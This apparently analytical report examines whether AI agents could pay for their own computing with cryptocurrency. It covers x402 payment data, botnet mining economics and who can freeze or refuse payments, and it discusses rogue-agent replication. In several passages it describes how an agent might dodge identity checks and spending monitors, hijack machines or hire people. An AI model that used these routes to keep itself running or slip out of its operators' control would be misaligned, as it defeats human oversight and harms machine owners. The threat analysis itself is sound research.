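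The Automaton, an open-source AI agent from 2026, is supposed to fund itself by earning the money for its own computer. Its creator, Sigil, defines it partly by the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), he said that thousands of these agents were running and that they used up $1,000 of server credit within minutes as they competed for revenue. That spending is not evidence that the agents can earn money. Sigil has also bought more physical servers for the project, so a person is still paying for hardware.

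### How much agents pay and earn

Published totals for x402 differ by a factor of more than a hundred, mostly because they count different things. Visa reports about $15 million since the launch, after adjustments. FintecDaily, citing the analysis company Chainalysis, reports more than $50 million up to September 2026. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) reports $2.6 billion for August 2026 alone, but includes every payment that uses the same kind of signed authorisation. A single contract that moves money between blockchains received 88% of the Bitquery total.

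The most careful attempt to find the agents is *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), from the analysis company TRM Labs. Hodge started with all the payments that known facilitators had handled since May 2025 and removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. A blockchain does not record whether an AI agent or an ordinary script made a payment, so he applied a loose test and a strict one. The loose test accepted any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The strict test also required that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public register of agents or have paid more than one seller.

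| What Hodge counted | Value | Share of likely commerce |
|---|---|---|
| All payments through known facilitators | $52.7 million | – |
| Likely commerce | $25.6 million | 100% |
| Possible agents, loose test | about $1.9 million | 7.5% |
| Probable agents, strict test | about $150,000 | 0.6% |

Hodge acknowledges that both tests miss an agent that keeps buying the same thing at the same price. He estimates that the agents currently spend $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

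Bitquery reports a higher but still small figure for agents, about $57,000 for August on two blockchains, Base and Polygon. That looks too low, because a one-cent payment cycle on Polygon accounts for all of it, and one wallet on Base would add roughly $55,000 a month. That wallet made 13.2 million payments of about 0.7 cents each in 52 days. Either the Polygon cycle or the Base wallet could be an automated test with no AI involved.

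What agents buy matters more than how much they spend. FintecDaily reports that AI inference is the largest category of purchases, at perhaps two cents an answer. An agent with a little money can therefore already buy some of the inference it runs on without opening an account.

Earning the money looks harder. In August, the median seller on Base took in $2.50, and fewer than 6% of July's sellers made another sale. Most of July's sellers had barely tried, but among the 95 with at least 1,000 payments that month, 97% were still trading. The data do not show how many sellers were agents or whether any covered their costs.

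An anonymous blog, samiopenlife, describes an AI agent that spent $2,370 in 79 days, or $30 a day, and earned $50. All five ways it tried to earn money failed within the first 40 days. Websites suspended or limited its accounts, one job market rejected its bids, and another never produced any work. Nobody has confirmed the story, but none of the failures it describes happened because the agent had nowhere to receive money.

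*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper from the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley, is more optimistic, arguing that wallets, cloud services and capable agents already provide the parts of a self-funding program. In one of its diagrams, an agent earns $5 for work such as designing a poster and pays 75 cents in running costs, though these figures are illustrative and do not come from a trial. As of June 2026, the anonymous Rogue AI Agent Tracker (2026) had not yet recorded an agent independently acquiring new infrastructure or surviving for long in the wild.

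### Who can refuse or freeze the money

Permissionless money removes the bank between payer and recipient. It does not oblige anyone to pay, trade or sell.

| Step | Who can refuse or freeze |
|---|---|
| Receiving coins | a mining pool or customer can refuse to pay; nobody has to approve the recipient |
| Keeping Bitcoin or Monero | nobody can freeze the coins from outside, but whoever controls the machine may be able to take them |
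| Keeping a stablecoin such as USDC | the issuer can freeze the coins |
| Exchanging coins | an exchange can refuse the customer, the coins or the whole currency |
| Buying computing power | the seller can refuse the order or switch off the machine later |

A mining pool can stop a miner from receiving more coins by banning its wallet, as one pool did to two of the Freebuf campaign's wallets. The miner keeps the coins already paid out and can move to another pool. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found people on criminal forums discussing "friendly" pools that seldom banned users who behaved like botnets, and some forum members offered private pools. A ban across most pools would therefore reduce income for longer than the interruption caused by a single pool's ban.

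In practice, coins belong to whoever holds the private key, the secret number that authorises payments from an address. A human thief can write the key on paper, but an agent has to store it on some computer. If the computer's owner wipes it, the agent loses the money unless it has another copy of the key.

Almost all x402 payments use a currency that its issuer can freeze. Hodge found that 99.6% of the money moved in USDC, a stablecoin whose issuer, Circle, aims to keep each coin worth a dollar. Circle can block any address from sending or receiving USDC. An agent that mined Monero would hold coins nobody could freeze, but nearly every x402 seller asks for USDC, so the agent would first have to exchange its Monero.

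**Exchanging.** An exchange normally identifies its customers, and it can freeze coins they have deposited. It can also drop a currency, as KuCoin announced it would do with Monero in November 2026. The price then fell, which cost every holder money even though nobody had frozen any coins. People can still trade directly with each other, but they have to find someone willing to take the other side of each trade.

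Tracing gives an exchange a reason to refuse particular coins. Monero's concealment is imperfect, but it makes tracing harder than it is with Bitcoin. Even perfect concealment would not force an exchange to accept Monero, and an exchange that cannot check where coins came from may prefer not to handle them at all.

**Buying computing power.** *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Amazon and JPMorgan block AI agents that can already pay. Cloud providers can ask customers who they are, but Ho opened an account with another man's details. *Self-Sovereign Agent* says a growing number of services accept cryptocurrency for inference, computing and storage.

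Although a blockchain payment is hard to reverse, a provider that becomes suspicious can still turn off the machine after the sale.

The facilitators are another possible point of control. Bitquery found that 20 wallets relayed nine out of ten payments on Base in August, and that a single source had funded all 20. The wallets' unknown operator could refuse a payer, who would then need another facilitator.

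Spending limits work less well. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, announced wallets for agents in August 2026. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026), the wallets' controls limit single payments but not sequences of payments, and users could only reserve a name when the wallets were announced. Even a one-dollar limit per payment would not have stopped the Base wallet that spent about $92,000 in payments of less than a cent each.

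### When a machine pays for its replacement

A resource loop can continue only if each machine, before its owner or provider takes it back, earns more than it costs to replace:

**days a machine lasts × (daily earnings − daily running costs) > cost of replacing it**

The best historical figures come from Huang's work on Bitcoin botnets. The table applies the condition to them, assuming that each infected computer costs half a cent to a cent and stays infected for a week. It leaves out the costs of software, servers and upkeep, which are unknown.

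| Date | Earnings per computer per day | Earnings in a week | Earnings per dollar of replacement cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 2012 | over 1 cent | over 7 cents | over $7 |
| End of November 2013 | 0.31 cents | 2.2 cents | $2.20–$4.30 |
| Late February 2014 | under 0.1 cents | under 0.7 cents | under $0.70–$1.40 |

On these figures, botnets could have paid for their own growth in 2012. But the traced operations stayed tiny, perhaps because upkeep cost more than outsiders knew, sellers had few additional computers at that price, or the operators preferred to spend the money rather than reinvest it. An agent might not share that preference, so the botnets' failure to grow is weak evidence that an agent's botnet would also have failed to grow.

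The loop in the table depends on buying access to more victims' computers. An agent that rented computers lawfully instead would soon run out of money, even if it could easily make the payments, because mining earned far less than the machines' rental price in both Parks's case and Sysdig's estimate for TeamTNT.

An agent also has to pay for its own reasoning, unless it steals that as well. At the end of November 2013, a botnet of 10,000 low-end computers earned $31 a day, barely more than the $30 a day that samiopenlife's agent spent. Simple mining software runs without an agent's reasoning, but then the agent isn't repairing anything or looking for new machines.

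Nobody has published a complete set of current figures for this calculation. At least four are missing:

- how long an agent could keep a machine before somebody noticed;
- what a replacement would cost once the agent needed thousands of them;
- how much the agent would spend on inference to keep the operation going;
- how much value it would lose in exchanging coins for money that sellers accept.

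Even a loop that passed this test would not grow forever by mining, because all Monero miners share the same limited supply of new coins.

### Is legal identity the real obstacle?

Identity checks gave models trouble in *RepliBench*, and the worry about permissionless money is that it could let an agent avoid them. A bank can require a passport, but sending coins on a blockchain requires no identification. An agent could then spend its earnings on computing power without proving that it is a person, as long as a few sellers accept coins without checking who is paying and can supply the machines it needs.

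Ordinary financial monitoring may not catch the payments either. Hodge points out that agents' payments are too small to trigger rules about large sums and too numerous for rules about frequency to work. Controls that rely on a person to confirm a purchase don't work when no person is involved. Axios described cryptocurrency as a "pathway into the economy" for agents and mentioned an agent that had started looking for a job without being told to.

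*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, argues that a wallet does not make an agent autonomous. A wallet lets a program pay automatically, but it does not make the program more intelligent or stop an administrator from shutting down its servers. Agents can also use ordinary financial systems. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025), a paper mainly about the harms cryptocurrency could enable, lists several products that let agents buy things on a customer's behalf through card networks or bank accounts.

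InfoQ (2026) describes incidents in which an agent, or someone using a leaked credential, ran up thousands of dollars in cloud charges before anyone noticed, because billing alerts lag about a day behind the spending. The account holder has already passed the identity check, so neither the agent nor a thief with the key needs cryptocurrency.

Sceptics can also argue that an agent might earn little. An agent selling ordinary online work would compete with companies that run similar models on cheaper, bulk-bought computing power. Competition pushes prices towards those companies' costs, which may be lower than the agent's. The Automaton's creator expects that cheaper inference will lead to more agents than people, but it would also lower the price of an agent's work, not just its bills.

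Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, considered an agent running on a graphics processor that rents for $1 an hour. If the agent could reliably earn that much, it could keep itself running, and any extra income could pay for copies. He expected the number of copies to level off eventually, but feared that people would by then be unable to remove them all.

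One reply to Segerie's argument was that, although crime is hard to prevent, it is relatively easy to stop an agent from paying for computing power. Graphics processors are expensive physical goods, and an agent spending large sums on them would have to deceive sellers and the police for a long time. The counter-argument was that too many suitable processors are already privately owned, that some sellers ask few questions, and that an agent could pay people to act for it. Stopping every purchase might be impossible even with a determined effort.

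Both can be right, because they concern different amounts of computing power. Those who doubted that anyone could stop every purchase did not claim that rogue agents could obtain even 5% of the world's graphics processors. A rogue agent might need only a handful of careless sellers to keep a few hundred copies running, but to compete with a leading AI company it would need data centres. Those have few owners, who know their large customers.

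The size of the model matters for the same reason. Permissionless money could remove one of the last checks on an agent whose model is small enough to run on a home graphics card. If the model needs data-centre machines, a lack of income or hardware would probably stop the agent first.

### What thieves needed other people for

Human thieves usually wanted money they could spend in shops, so most had to use an exchange or another business that dealt with people, as the operators of the traced Bitcoin botnets did. The LLMjacking reseller that Pillar Security followed also took PayPal, presumably because some customers found it easier than cryptocurrency.

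An agent that only wanted inference or rented machines could pay in coins if sellers accepted them. It could then avoid converting the coins to dollars, the step where exchanges and police have often found it easiest to identify human criminals. But these cases cannot show that an agent would manage alone, because each involved a person who could open accounts, answer a provider's questions or collect the money.

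Many criminals needed help too. On the forums that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil studied, sellers offered complete mining packages with a guarantee period and maintenance, and miners looked for partners. An agent with coins could also hire people, as Maxwell expected StorJ to do. They could take the payment and do nothing, or report the agent to the police. Maxwell's programs could withhold an investor's money until a new copy worked, but an agent that paid a stranger in advance would not have that protection and could not go to court.
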